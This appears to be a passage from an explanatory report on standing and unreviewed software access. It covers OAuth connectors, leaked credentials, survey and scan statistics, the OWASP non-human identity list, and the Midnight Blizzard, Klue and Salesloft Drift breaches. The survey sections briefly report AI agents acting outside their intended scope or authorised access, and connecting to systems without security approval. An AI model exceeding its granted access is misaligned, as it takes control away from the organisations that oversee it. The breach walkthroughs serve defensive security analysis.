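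A register also lists only what somebody puts in it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* reports that 82% of organisations surveyed had found an AI agent or workflow in the past year that their security or IT staff hadn't known about. The Vercel employee's office tool could easily have been missing from even a well-kept register, because the person who should have reported it may not have thought of it as company software.

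### The cost of switching something off

Suppose Neil comes across the connector in a list three years later. He vaguely remembers it, and the colleague in finance who asked for it has left. If he withdraws its access and somebody still depends on the reports, he will hear about it quickly, but nothing will happen that day, and probably not that year, if he leaves it alone.

Sensible people can leave access in place even when the company would be better off withdrawing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that withdrawing the access has a one in ten chance of breaking something that would cost £2,000 to repair. The expected cost is £200, once. Suppose also that each year there is a one in 500 chance that a thief uses the access and does £500,000 of damage. The expected cost of leaving it is then £1,000 a year, so Calder should withdraw it. But Neil would take the blame for a broken report,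 whereas a theft may never happen, or may happen after he has moved to another job.

There is little direct evidence that administrators leave access in place because they fear disrupting operations. HSToday's *Summary of Selected DHS Components that did not Consistently Restrict Access* describes three agencies that did not apply required security settings and updates because of this fear, but these cases do not involve removing access. Watson suspects that fear of interruptions also discourages time limits on OAuth authorisations.

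The premise is also weaker for some programs than for others. If Neil cuts off the connector by mistake, he can press "Connect" again and have it working in ten minutes, with one night's figures to copy by hand. But several scripts, written by people who have since left, may share an old service account's password, and nobody can say in advance which of them will fail if the account is cut off.

Switching off an account to see whether anyone complains works only if the complaints come quickly. The program that collects figures for Calder's annual accounts runs every January. If Neil removed its access in February, he would hear nothing for eleven months and might reasonably conclude that nobody needed it.

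Withdrawing Hannah's access when she resigns carries almost none of this risk, because her work at Calder ends on the same day. Her move to purchasing is more like the connector's case. She may still have old quotes to finish, so her former manager has a reason to leave her access to customers in place for a few weeks, and nothing in particular to prompt its removal afterward.

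## How common unreviewed access is

Calder's connector is fictional and the Vercel breach is only one case, so neither shows how common unreviewed access is. To measure that, a researcher would have to take a random sample of companies, list every authorisation that a program holds in each, and establish when a person last checked it. None of the studies described here did that. They do give good reason to think that many companies keep poor track of their software's access, and that leaked credentials often keep working for years. But they don't support any particular percentage of unreviewed authorisations, and the best-known figures mostly measure other things.

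Nearly all the figures come from firms that sell products for finding, limiting or managing access. These firms benefit when customers worry, so their questions and definitions need close reading. But they also have much of the data, so ignoring them would be a mistake.

### Surveys of security staff

A widely quoted survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, found that 78% of organisations have no "documented and formally adopted policies" for creating or removing AI identities (*79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities*, 2026). CSA collected the 383 responses online in August and September 2025 and published the results in January 2026. Oasis Security, which sells an identity security platform, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. CSA's researchers analysed the answers.

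Having a formal policy doesn't show that a company reviews its accounts, and a company without one may still check them all. "AI identity" is also a loose term. According to the page for the full report, most respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) took it to include service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots, so some may have been thinking of ordinary automation such as a backup script. A less quoted but more useful result is that more than 16% of organisations don't track the creation of new AI-related identities, since they can't review identities they don't know exist.

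*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports another CSA survey, which received 228 responses online in January 2026. The sponsor, Aembit, sells access management for agents and other programs, and it too helped write the questions. 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than their tasks require (53% "somewhat" and 21% "strongly").

A respondent could agree with that statement whether their company had one over-permissioned agent among fifty or gave every agent administrator rights. Some may not have been describing their own company, since 18% said it used no AI agents. CSA also asked more concretely how often agents inherit access originally meant for a person or another system. Respondents answered "often" (19%), "sometimes" (33%), or "rarely or never" (29%), and 19% were unsure. Baron's summary adds the first two figures and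 reports that more than half inherit access "at least sometimes".

Only 32% of respondents could "very clearly" tell an agent's actions from a person's. According to the summary, which omits "very", the other 68% could not "clearly distinguish" them, but that group presumably includes people who can do so fairly clearly.

Sampling error matters less in these two surveys than who chose to respond. The respondents were people willing to fill in an online questionnaire about agents or non-human identities, and nobody knows how their companies differ from the rest. If they had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points for the 74% and four for the 78%.

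The third widely quoted survey is larger, with 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), an article on the news site Help Net Security, reports the results. Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between a company's systems, sponsored the survey. 70% of respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. That figure would include a company that has stopped approving an agent's replies to routine emails but still approves everything else, so it doesn't measure how many companies let their agents act unsupervised.

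The wording of a survey question can change the results a lot. Zorz also reports that 84% of respondents told Illumio they had visibility into how AI systems reach data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 26% of the same respondents, who came from ten countries or regions, said an AI agent or tool had connected to their systems in the past year without security approval. Of the survey results, this is the closest to what happened at Vercel. The true percentage is probably higher, because respondents could report only the connections they had noticed. A 2025 survey cited by Microsoft found that 29% of employees used unsanctioned AI agents for work. At Calder that would be 58 people, though some of their agents might have no access to company systems.

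Illumio sells network segmentation, and its choice of questions reflects that interest. For example, 69% of respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, which is close to the company's own sales argument. But Illumio also published the less convenient result that only 27% thought advanced AI had made network segmentation more important.

### Survey answers about standing access

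In a survey for Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers said that an average of 39% of privileged access at their organisations was under a just-in-time or zero-standing-privilege model, in which permission exists only while someone needs it. Palo Alto Networks concludes that most organisations still rely on standing access. The company sells identity security products, and it commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to run the survey in March and April 2026.

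That conclusion is reasonable for privileged access in general, but it may not apply to programs. When the survey asked how organisations define a privileged identity, only 15% chose the definition that covers machine identities with access to sensitive data. Most of the others chose definitions limited to people, such as administrators or developers. Many of them were probably thinking of staff like Neil, rather than connectors, when they estimated the 39%. The share for software could well be lower, since most programs run unattended.

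In a Delinea survey, 74% of organisations said their programs and agents needed standing access to meet uptime expectations, and 59% said they had no viable alternative, according to Help Net Security's *The hidden risk of non-human identities in AI adoption*. The article gives no sample size and Delinea sells an alternative to standing access, so this is weak evidence that companies leave access in place to avoid interruptions.

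Answers also vary with the respondent's job. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 54% of top executives believed their organisation was completely effective at continuously enforcing least privilege, while 61% of practitioners disagreed. About 86% of respondents were top executives or senior managers, so the survey's overall figures mostly reflect the views of senior staff, which were more optimistic on this question.

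### What respondents can know

Security staff are good witnesses to their own procedures and to the gaps in their own knowledge. When a third of Baron's respondents said they didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed, there was little reason to doubt them. Other CSA surveys have produced similar admissions:

- Only 21% keep a real-time inventory of their active agents, according to Strata (2026), which sells identity software and sponsored the survey.
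- Only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Token Security sponsored this one.
- Only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner, in a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance ran with Zenity, a seller of agent security software.
- In 2024, before most companies had agents, only 19% had automated the withdrawal of API keys, and 38% had little or no view of the suppliers connected to their systems through OAuth. These figures come from Astrix Security's *The State of Non-Human Identity Security*, based on about 800 respondents.

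These results agree, but their agreement only partly confirms them, because the same organization ran all the surveys and the sponsors sell to the same customers.

Staff are much less reliable sources for quantities that nobody has counted. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the software company Gravitee surveyed 750 technology executives and estimated that major US and UK firms have 7,239,650 AI agents, of which 2,445,553 act without approval. These totals come from the executives' answers rather than a direct count. If Strata's figure is even roughly right, most executives have no up-to-date list to answer from.

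Survey results on incidents vary just as widely. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 decision-makers for the security vendor Cequence, and 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, according to TechInformed. More than half of those cases were near misses. In Illumio's survey, 76% reported "at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign", a category that included bad advice even if nobody followed it. Economist Enterprise, with support from the data-security company Rubrik, surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers, and AAP reports that 98% had experienced a disruptive incident involving an agent. All of Economist Enterprise's respondents already ran agents in live systems, whereas some of Cequence's were only evaluating them. Differences in wording and respondents could account for much of the gap between 65% and 98%.

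### Scans of real systems

Some vendors examine working systems instead of surveying people about them. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, scans public code on GitHub and tests whether the passwords and keys in it work. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives results for credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026, so about one in twelve of those working in January 2025 had stopped working a year later.

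GitGuardian also gives the share still working for credentials leaked in later years.

| Year of the leak | Still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Nearly a quarter of the credentials leaked in 2025 had already stopped working, but only 36% of those leaked in 2022 had. Unless owners in 2022 were unusually careless, most people who replace a leaked credential seem to do so within months, and those who haven't replaced it by then mostly don't do so later.

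This is much stronger evidence than an opinion, because GitGuardian tested the credentials. It also automatically emails people when it finds a credential in their public code, so many owners had probably been warned. But the 64% covers only credentials that worked when GitGuardian found them and that it could test. GitHub also hosts hobby projects and students' exercises, and companies may manage access better or worse than the people behind those projects. Testing whether a key works doesn't show what it can reach. GitGuardian rates about 10% of working credentials as inherently low-impact, for example because they open only a test system.

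The percentage of credentials that still work can depend heavily on which credentials a study starts with. In an attack known as Shai-Hulud 2, malicious code packages collected credentials from thousands of computers. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 of them and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 (about 11%) still worked, compared with 64% in the GitHub study. The GitHub study began with credentials that had worked once, while the 11% is a share of everything that GitGuardian's software recognised as a secret, including any that had expired long before or that it couldn't test.

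Among customers of GitGuardian's product for governing non-human identities, long-lived secrets made up 60.4% of the problems the product flagged. This third figure is easy to misquote because it is a share of the problems, not of all secrets. If Calder had 1,000 keys and the product flagged ten of them, six for being long-lived, the figure would be 60% even though 99% of the keys had no problem.

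Permissions are harder to assess than credentials, as two reports from another vendor, Entro Security, illustrate. Help Net Security's *The proliferation of non-human identities* repeats the claim from Entro's earlier report that 97% of non-human identities have excessive privileges. Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, uses data Entro gathered from 27 million identities in the first half of 2025. Nearly 9% of the identities on Amazon's cloud had more access than they used, and 5.5% had administrator privileges.

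The 97% covers non-human identities in general, while the 9% covers only those on Amazon's cloud, and the two reports may also have tested for excessive access differently. The earlier report's method was looser. Entro Security lists customer data and secondary data among its sources, and SecurityBrief describes a mixture of quantitative analysis and "qualitative insights from industry observations". The 9% is more clearly defined and deserves more weight, but it applies only to Entro's customers' identities on Amazon's cloud.

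Even with a clear definition, a scan can wrongly list permissions as excessive. Calder's annual-accounts program runs in January and uses all its permissions then, but a scan of the three months to June would show none of them in use and might list them all as excessive. Comparing permissions with use is a sensible way to identify candidates for removal, but someone still has to find out what the program is for.

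Cabra also reports that 7.5% of machine identities in the cloud were between five and ten years old, and that over 2% of active secrets were more than ten years old. Age only suggests neglect, since a program may need the same access for a decade and somebody may review it every year. A scanner can read a key's creation date and often the date it was last used, but it can detect a past review only if the company recorded it.

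Cabra acknowledges that Entro's customers are unlikely to be typical. He argues that the problem is probably much worse elsewhere, because these customers already take it seriously. He may be right, but companies may also buy such a product because their access is poorly managed or because they have far more cloud software than most. Either would make Entro's figures higher than is typical. The sample covers 27 million identities, but if a few big customers own most of them, it mainly describes those customers.

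The Homeland Security audits of staff accounts suggest a better method, because the auditors were not selling a product and could check each account against the date its holder left. A similar study of software would check when each program's permissions were last reviewed and report any missing review date as a finding.

### Why the identity ratios disagree

Many articles on this subject begin with the ratio of non-human to human identities. Okta's *The hidden threat in your stack* (2025) puts it at as much as 50 to 1 in some enterprises. CyberArk's 2025 survey of 2,600 security decision-makers found a ratio of 82 to 1, according to VentureBeat's *Machine identities outnumber humans 82 to 1, legacy IAM can't keep up*. TechIntelPro's *ManageEngine study machine identities now 100x human driving IAM consolidation in 2026* reports 100 to 1 or more, from a survey of 515 identity and security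 leaders in the United States and Canada. Palo Alto Networks' average is 109 to 1, and Entro's is 144 to 1. All five firms sell identity or access products, and a high ratio helps each of them argue that customers need those products.

They could all have reached such different answers without inventing anything. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose Calder, with its 200 staff, counted its non-human identities.

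| What Calder includes | Added | Running total | Ratio to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service accounts and connected applications | 300 | 300 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Roles for cloud servers | 500 | 800 | 4 to 1 |
| API keys and stored passwords | 1,200 | 2,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Certificates | 2,000 | 4,000 | 20 to 1 |
| Unexpired access and refresh tokens | 16,000 | 20,000 | 100 to 1 |

The company's software has the same access in every row. Neil's connector counts once as an application, again for its secret, and at least once more for its tokens. Okta and Palo Alto Networks both count credentials as non-human identities. Okta's list includes API keys and OAuth tokens, and Palo Alto Networks' includes secrets, certificates and tokens.

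The ratio also depends on which humans are counted. If half of Calder's staff work in the warehouse and have no accounts, dividing by human accounts instead of employees doubles the ratio from 100:1 to 200:1.

The ratio also depends on whose systems a vendor counts. A software company that builds and tests its products automatically may have hundreds of machine accounts for each employee, while a tile wholesaler has a handful, and the software company is more likely to be an Entro customer. The ratio also varies by country. ITWeb reports that it was 92 to 1 for South Africa in the Palo Alto Networks survey.

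AI agents have made the ratios even harder to compare. Palo Alto Networks' figure of 109 machine identities per human includes 79 AI agents, which leaves 30 of every other kind. *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* presents the figure as a rise from 82 to 1 the year before. If most of those 82 were service accounts, keys and certificates, the number of these per human fell by more than half in a year. That is hard to believe, because respondents expected machine identities to grow by 77% over the next year. More probably, respondents classified the same things differently or guessed. At the survey's average, Calder would have 15,800 AI agents.

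Entro's trend has a similar problem. SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* gives the previous year's ratio as 92 to 1, so the ratio rose by 56%. But Cabra puts the growth in non-human identities at 44%. If both figures describe the same companies, their human accounts must have fallen by about 8%. A change in Entro's customers would explain the difference more easily.

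A company with a high ratio can't review its software's access by reading through a list once a year. It is a poor measure of danger, though, because good practice can raise the ratio. For example, Neil should have created a separate, limited Salesforce user. That would have added one non-human identity at Calder but greatly reduced how much the company could lose.

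## Permissions broader than their purpose, or older than it

Calder's connector had too much access from its first afternoon. Other programs start with only the permissions they need but keep them after the work is over. Leftover access is in a sense the extreme case of excess, since a program whose project has ended needs no access at all. A reviewer may be able to find leftover access just by asking whether the project still exists, but judging whether access is too broad requires knowing what the program does and which records it needs.

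### How access becomes too broad

Some permissions can't be narrowed, and others are broad unless someone restricts them. In its 2024 security guidance, Microsoft described a permission called ApplicationImpersonation, which let a program do anything in a mailbox that the mailbox's user could do. Companies granted it to video-conferencing and customer-record systems that handled mail or calendars for their users. Unless its scope was limited, it could give those systems access to every mailbox in the organisation.

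Suppose Calder buys a tool for booking its three meeting rooms, each with a mailbox for invitations. With an unlimited permission of this kind, the tool could also read the mail of all two hundred employees. The same guidance recommends restricting an application to named mailboxes. That takes more work, because somebody has to list the three mailboxes and remember to add a fourth when the company adds a meeting room.

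Software also gets more access than it needs through trial and error. Suppose a developer writes a script that matches bank payments to orders. The first run stops because the script can't read invoices, so the developer adds that permission. The second run stops because the script can't access customer accounts, and the third because it can't access refunds. After the fourth failure, the developer gives the script an administrator's role, intending to reduce its access the following week, but forgets once the script works.

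Ordinary testing catches only missing permissions, because surplus ones don't produce error messages. To find the surplus, Neil would have to go back later and compare the permissions the script has with the ones it uses.

Developers should test new programs on invented data, in a system separate from the real one. But invented data may not reproduce a fault that customers are complaining about, so somebody connects the test program to the real system, usually intending to disconnect it afterwards. People tend to protect test systems lightly because those systems normally hold nothing worth stealing. Once a test program is connected to the real data, an attacker who guesses one weak test password can reach that data too.

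### How access outlives its purpose

Suppose Calder's warehouse tried a courier's parcel-tracking service for six weeks. Neil made an API key so the courier's developer could read delivery addresses. The trial ended with a phone call between the warehouse manager and the courier, but nobody told Neil, so the key stayed valid. A year later the developer changed jobs, and the year after that the warehouse manager retired. By then the key was in a settings file at the courier, in several backups and in an old email, and nobody at either company remembered what it was for.

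The key's access is now dormant and orphaned. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) warns that such leftover identities are especially useful to insiders. For example, the courier's former developer might still have a copy of the key and could use it without breaking into anything.

Dormant access is usually easier to find than orphaned access, because many systems record when a credential was last used. Neil could sort his list of keys by that date and see that this one had been idle for years. Sorting by date would not help him find an orphaned account that programs still use every night.

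Dormant access is also safer to withdraw. If nobody has used a key since a six-week trial, probably no working process depends on it, so the fear of breaking something should count for little. Misuse of a dormant key is also easier for Calder to spot than misuse of a busy one, because any use is suspicious. But this only helps if Neil has set up an alert, and someone who has forgotten a key is unlikely to have done that.

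GitGuardian's *OWASP Top 10 Non-Human Identity Risks* states that access keys and service accounts stay active longer than they should "more often than not". The article gives no count for this, but the claim is believable because most of the leaked credentials GitGuardian tested still worked years later.

### Four entries on the OWASP list

OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks of non-human identities has separate entries for these problems. The numbers and titles below come from NHI Mgmt Group's *The OWASP Non-Human Identity (NHI) Top-10 Risks* (2025). The cases from Calder are invented.

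| Entry | What goes wrong | A case at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| NHI1, Improper Offboarding | An identity stays active after an employee leaves, a service closes or a supplier's work ends. | The courier's key still works years after the trial. |
| NHI5, Overprivileged NHIs | A program has more permissions than its task needs. | The connector can reach whatever Neil can reach. |
| NHI7, Long-Lived Secrets | A password, key or token works for years or never expires. | The courier's key has no expiry date. |
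| NHI8, Environment Isolation | Test and production systems are not properly separate. | A test copy of the ordering program can change real orders. |

The courier's key appears twice because an expiry date can end access that a company forgets to withdraw. If the key had lasted 90 days, it would have stopped working soon after the trial. The remaining six entries cover matters such as leaked secrets, weak authentication and employees who log in with a program's account.

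Improper offboarding ranks first, but the ranking is a matter of judgement. According to Skverer, the contributors scored each risk on how easily an attacker could exploit it, how much damage it could do, how common it is and how hard it is to detect. When scoring ease of exploitation, they assumed that the weakness was already present and that the attacker had the necessary skill. When scoring damage, they assumed the worst case. They used data on real breaches as well as their own experience. They worked for security companies, including Astrix Security, Palo Alto and Snyk, so they knew the field well and stood to benefit if it seemed important.

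The Microsoft breach described below can't count as independent support for the list, because OWASP cites it as one of the incidents that inspired the project, according to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP NHI Top 10*. The Klue breach is a fairer test, since it happened more than a year after the list came out.

### Midnight Blizzard: a test application with corporate access

On 12 January 2024 Microsoft's security team detected an intruder in the company's own corporate systems. It identified the intruder as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft gives this account of the attack:

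1. The group guessed the password of an old account in a test tenant. (A tenant is one organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud services.) It used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. In this case it chose a limited number of accounts and made few attempts, so that the failures would not trigger a block, and it sent its traffic through home internet connections to look like ordinary users. The account had no multi-factor authentication, so the password was enough.
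2. From that account, the group found and took over an old test OAuth application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. It created more OAuth applications, which it controlled.
4. It created a new user account in order to give those applications consent in the corporate environment.
5. It used the old test application to grant the new ones a role called "full_access_as_app", which gives access to mailboxes.
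6. The new applications logged in to Microsoft's email service and went after corporate email accounts.

In the second step, the intruder moved from a test system into Microsoft's corporate environment. This was probably possible because Entra separates an application's global definition from its local service principals. If the definition was in the test tenant, the intruder could take control of it there and then use whatever permissions its service principal had in the corporate environment. Microsoft doesn't explain why a test application had such access, who had approved it or how long it had been in place. Microsoft calls both the account and the application "legacy", which suggests that their age was also part of the problem.

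The fifth step shows how hard it can be to judge the breadth of a permission. The test application was dangerous because it could give roles to other applications. Nothing in Microsoft's account indicates that it could read mail itself, so a reviewer who asked for a list of every program with access to mailboxes might not have found it there. At Calder, the equivalent would be a program that can't open customer records but can edit other users' permissions. To be useful, a review therefore has to cover what a program could grant as well as what it can already reach. One alert that Microsoft recommends applies this principle by warning when a user or program receives permissions that it could use to make an account an administrator.

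A review would probably have caught the grant if it had covered applications in the corporate environment and the reviewer could see that one of the powerful ones was for testing. After the breach, Microsoft advised customers to look more closely at privileges that belong to an unknown identity, belong to one no longer in use, or don't fit their purpose. A test application's power to assign roles in the real system clearly doesn't fit its purpose.

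But several common kinds of review would have missed it. A review of employees' accounts would not have included an application. Whoever ran the test tenant might have reviewed it and judged it harmless, because the permissions were on the corporate side. And a reviewer with thousands of applications to check might have left an unfamiliar entry alone in case something depended on it. Nobody outside Microsoft knows what reviews it was carrying out at the time, so a reviewer may have looked at this application and approved it.

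Besides the grant, the attack needed a guessable password, an account without multi-factor authentication, and a route from that account to control of the application. The attackers then had to add a new user and new applications to the corporate environment, and give an application the very powerful "full_access_as_app" role, before anyone intervened. Microsoft has since published a detection rule for applications receiving that role.

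Microsoft gives some importance to the missing second factor and notes that its current policies would require one if the same team set up the tenant today. A second factor would very likely have stopped this attack at the first step. But the test application would still have had its access, and anyone who found another way into the test tenant could have used it. Withdrawing the application's corporate access would have confined an intruder to the test tenant however they got in, so the excessive grant looks like the more serious failure.

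The new applications also complicated the clean-up, because closing the old test account, or even deleting the test application, would not have removed the permissions that the group had since given to its own applications. Microsoft warns that attackers use OAuth applications to keep their access after losing the account they first broke into.

### Klue: a disused credential

Klue, a Vancouver company, sells software that gathers information about competitors for its customers' sales staff. Customers connect it to Salesforce and other services through OAuth, so Klue held tokens that gave access to many customers' systems.

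According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, on 11 June 2026 an attacker used a GitHub personal access token to add code to Klue's integration service, which connects Klue to software its customers use. A personal access token takes the place of a user's password on GitHub, where companies store and edit their code. The added code collected customers' OAuth credentials, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. The attacker used the Salesforce tokens to log in to customers' accounts and copy their sales records.

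The copying was fast. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports that ReliaQuest, a security company that was not a victim, found that automated scripts had extracted records over roughly 24 hours, with one burst of nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026). If Calder had 40,000 customer records, 20 successful requests could therefore copy them all, in about 18 seconds at the speed of that burst.

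On 12 June Salesforce told Klue that it suspected unauthorised activity from Klue's service. According to Klue's summary, Klue disabled the affected servers and the compromised GitHub tokens that same morning, and replaced its OAuth credentials. Datadog Security Labs reports that all customers' OAuth credentials were revoked on 13 June, the day Klue sent out a general warning. Salesforce disabled the Klue application on its side on 17 June. In its *Security Advisory*, Salesforce stated that the problem did not come from a vulnerability in its platform. The rest of the evidence is consistent with this, because the attacker used tokens that Salesforce had issued for a connection customers had approved.

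The extortion began on 16 June. Staff at the security company Huntress, one of Klue's customers, received emails that gave them 48 hours to respond. A group calling itself Icarus claimed responsibility and published data from Huntress and several other companies on 22 June.

Huntress (2026) found that the thieves had copied business contacts, price quotes and sales messages from its Salesforce account, but no passwords or payment card data. They copied everything they could reach, including a file from a connector to the payment service Stripe that Huntress had installed but never used. The file contained only a few fields, such as creation dates, and taking it did no harm because no payments had ever gone through the connector.

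### What is known about the credential

Huntress traces the break-in to a "long-disused but still active credential" that Klue had created to prototype a connection with another product and then abandoned. In its first public statement, quoted in BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*, Klue referred to "a compromised legacy credential associated with an integration service".

Klue spokesperson Katie Berg told TechCrunch that the company had originally given the credential to an outside supplier in 2022 for a pilot project, according to Boa Informação's *Klue confirma uso de credencial antiga em vazamento de dados* (2026). Klue did not answer when asked why nobody had revoked the credential after the pilot. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* adds that Klue has not identified who held the credential. The 2022 date is probably right,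 since a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing detail, but Klue has published no records to confirm it.

The relationship between the 2022 credential and the GitHub token is less clear. Klue's summary of the investigation doesn't mention the pilot or give the token's age or owner. It describes the token as "previously compromised" and reports that CrowdStrike, which Klue had hired to investigate, found no evidence of how the attacker obtained it. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, uses a different term, "service-account credential".

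These descriptions could all refer to the same thing. The simplest reading is that in 2022 Klue set up a GitHub account for a supplier's program, created a token for it, and left both in place when the pilot ended, but no public document confirms this. The summary also refers to disabling compromised tokens, in the plural, so more than one credential may have been involved. If the attacker used the old credential to obtain a newer token, Klue's failure to withdraw the old one would explain only part of the breach.

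Outsiders know even less about the number of victims. Several reports say 195 customers were affected, but that figure comes from a second criminal group. According to The Next Web, this group said it had taken the stolen data from Icarus, and it was demanding money from the companies on its list, which gave it a good reason to exaggerate. Huntress describes the list of nearly 200 names as unverified. Icarus reportedly told Klue that the second group had only samples of data from some of the customers, but Icarus is not a reliable source either.

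SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* counted roughly two dozen companies that had confirmed a compromise by late June. One was AlertMedia. The Next Web's list of confirmed victims includes Snyk, whose staff helped write the OWASP list. Two dozen is a minimum, since other companies may have told only their own customers. Klue has hundreds of customers, so a total of 195 is possible, but some never connected Klue to Salesforce and so had nothing there for the attacker to take.

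### Whether a review would have stopped the Klue breach

A credential left over from an abandoned pilot should be the easiest kind for a reviewer to catch. Nobody was using this one, and withdrawing it would probably have broken nothing. If Klue had reviewed all its credentials every January from 2023, it would have had four chances to withdraw this one before June 2026. Even if each review had only a 50% chance of catching it, the chance of missing it all four times would be one in sixteen.

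That calculation is too generous because it treats the four reviews as independent. If the credential was missing from the list in the first year, it was probably still missing in the fourth. A list built from staff records and company servers could easily leave out a token that the company once gave to a supplier. Repeating the review can catch a listed credential that a reviewer overlooked, but not one missing from the list.

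According to its summary, Klue already ran "regular secrets audits" during penetration tests, in which testers try to break in to find weaknesses. Such audits typically search for passwords and keys left in the wrong place, such as in a program's code. A carefully stored credential can pass that check even if the project it belonged to ended years ago.

The case fits the explanation that a program's access goes unreviewed because no event prompts anyone to look at it again. Even the end of the pilot evidently did not prompt a review. The case also fits the explanation that nobody owned the credential, but Klue has not said who held it, so this is uncertain. There is no sign that Klue kept the credential for fear of interrupting a service, which would be a strange reason to keep one for an abandoned prototype.

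A review by Klue's customers would have been much less likely to prevent the theft. Each would have seen a current supplier with a connection in regular use, and most would reasonably have approved it. But they might have reduced the data it could reach. LastPass, which makes a password manager, reported that the attacker obtained customers' names, phone numbers, email addresses and physical addresses, as well as information from support cases. Klue's software may have had a use for some of this, but a tool for comparing competitors probably did not need customers' physical addresses.

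Narrower permissions protected some data. Datadog Security Labs saw some of the attacker's requests fail because the account behind the connection wasn't allowed to read the requested table. Others failed for technical reasons, such as requesting too much at once. The denied requests show that limiting what an account can read still works when an attacker holds a valid token. Because the records could be copied so quickly, this may matter more than limiting the hours of access.

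Several other things had to go wrong at Klue. Somebody obtained the token by unknown means. The token allowed its holder to change the code of a service that handled customers' credentials, and the changed code reached the live system. Klue hasn't disclosed whether a second person normally had to approve such a change. As part of its repairs, Klue restricted its software builds to an approved list of automated steps and filtered the network connections those steps can make. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the attacker's code went through the automated build process and nothing there stopped it.

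The live service could also read many customers' tokens in a form that worked elsewhere, and the tokens kept working when the attacker used them from unfamiliar addresses. According to the summary, the first alarm came from Salesforce, about a day after the intrusion started. Klue might have noticed sooner with an alert on the old credential, which had been unused for years and so had no ordinary activity to confuse with the attack. Klue has since improved its logging on GitHub, blocked all personal access tokens and moved to credentials that expire.

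If the GitHub token really was the one from the 2022 pilot, its breadth mattered as much as its age. A supplier building a prototype needed, at most, permission to change its code. A token limited to that code would have given the attacker access to the abandoned prototype, but not to customers' credentials.

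## Standing access held by outside suppliers

Klue's old credential did so much damage because Klue held working tokens for many customers. The supplier of Calder's connector is in the same position. If it has 500 customers, its servers hold 500 refresh tokens, including Calder's, because it needs one for each customer to copy their sales records every night. Each token works for only one company's Salesforce account, but a thief who copies all the tokens can get into all 500 accounts.

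Calder's own login checks don't help in that case. Salesforce checked Neil's password and second proof of identity before he pressed "Allow", but it doesn't repeat those checks when a program presents the token, so even the best login protection wouldn't stop a thief with the token. Neil also can't watch for intruders on the server that stores the token, because the supplier owns that server.

Holding so many tokens also makes a supplier worth attacking. An attacker who would never spend five months breaking into one tile wholesaler might well spend that long on a supplier with access to 500 companies.

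### The Salesloft Drift breach

Salesloft sells software to sales departments. In 2024 it bought Drift, whose AI chatbot talks to visitors on a company's website and turns the conversations into sales leads in Salesforce. Drift therefore held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts and for other services they had connected.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the findings of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins. Mandiant traced the intrusion back to 22 March 2025. Between March and June the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

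Important parts of this are still unexplained. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not said how the intruder got into GitHub or moved from there to Amazon's cloud. According to Mandiant's closing summary, the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens, the type of credential later involved at Klue, and copied secrets from environment variables. One of those secrets may have given access to the Amazon environment, but Mandiant hasn't confirmed that or published when the OAuth tokens were taken.

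The thief used the tokens between 8 and 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thief ran queries to count a victim's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported data in bulk. Larsen told SecurityWeek that the thief had automated the process for each organisation with a Python program (*Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign*, 2025).

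The thief seems to have wanted credentials more than customer lists. After exporting the records, the thief searched them for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data. People paste these into support tickets when they ask for help. A chatbot's token could therefore lead a thief to a company's main database, even if the chatbot had no permission to read it.

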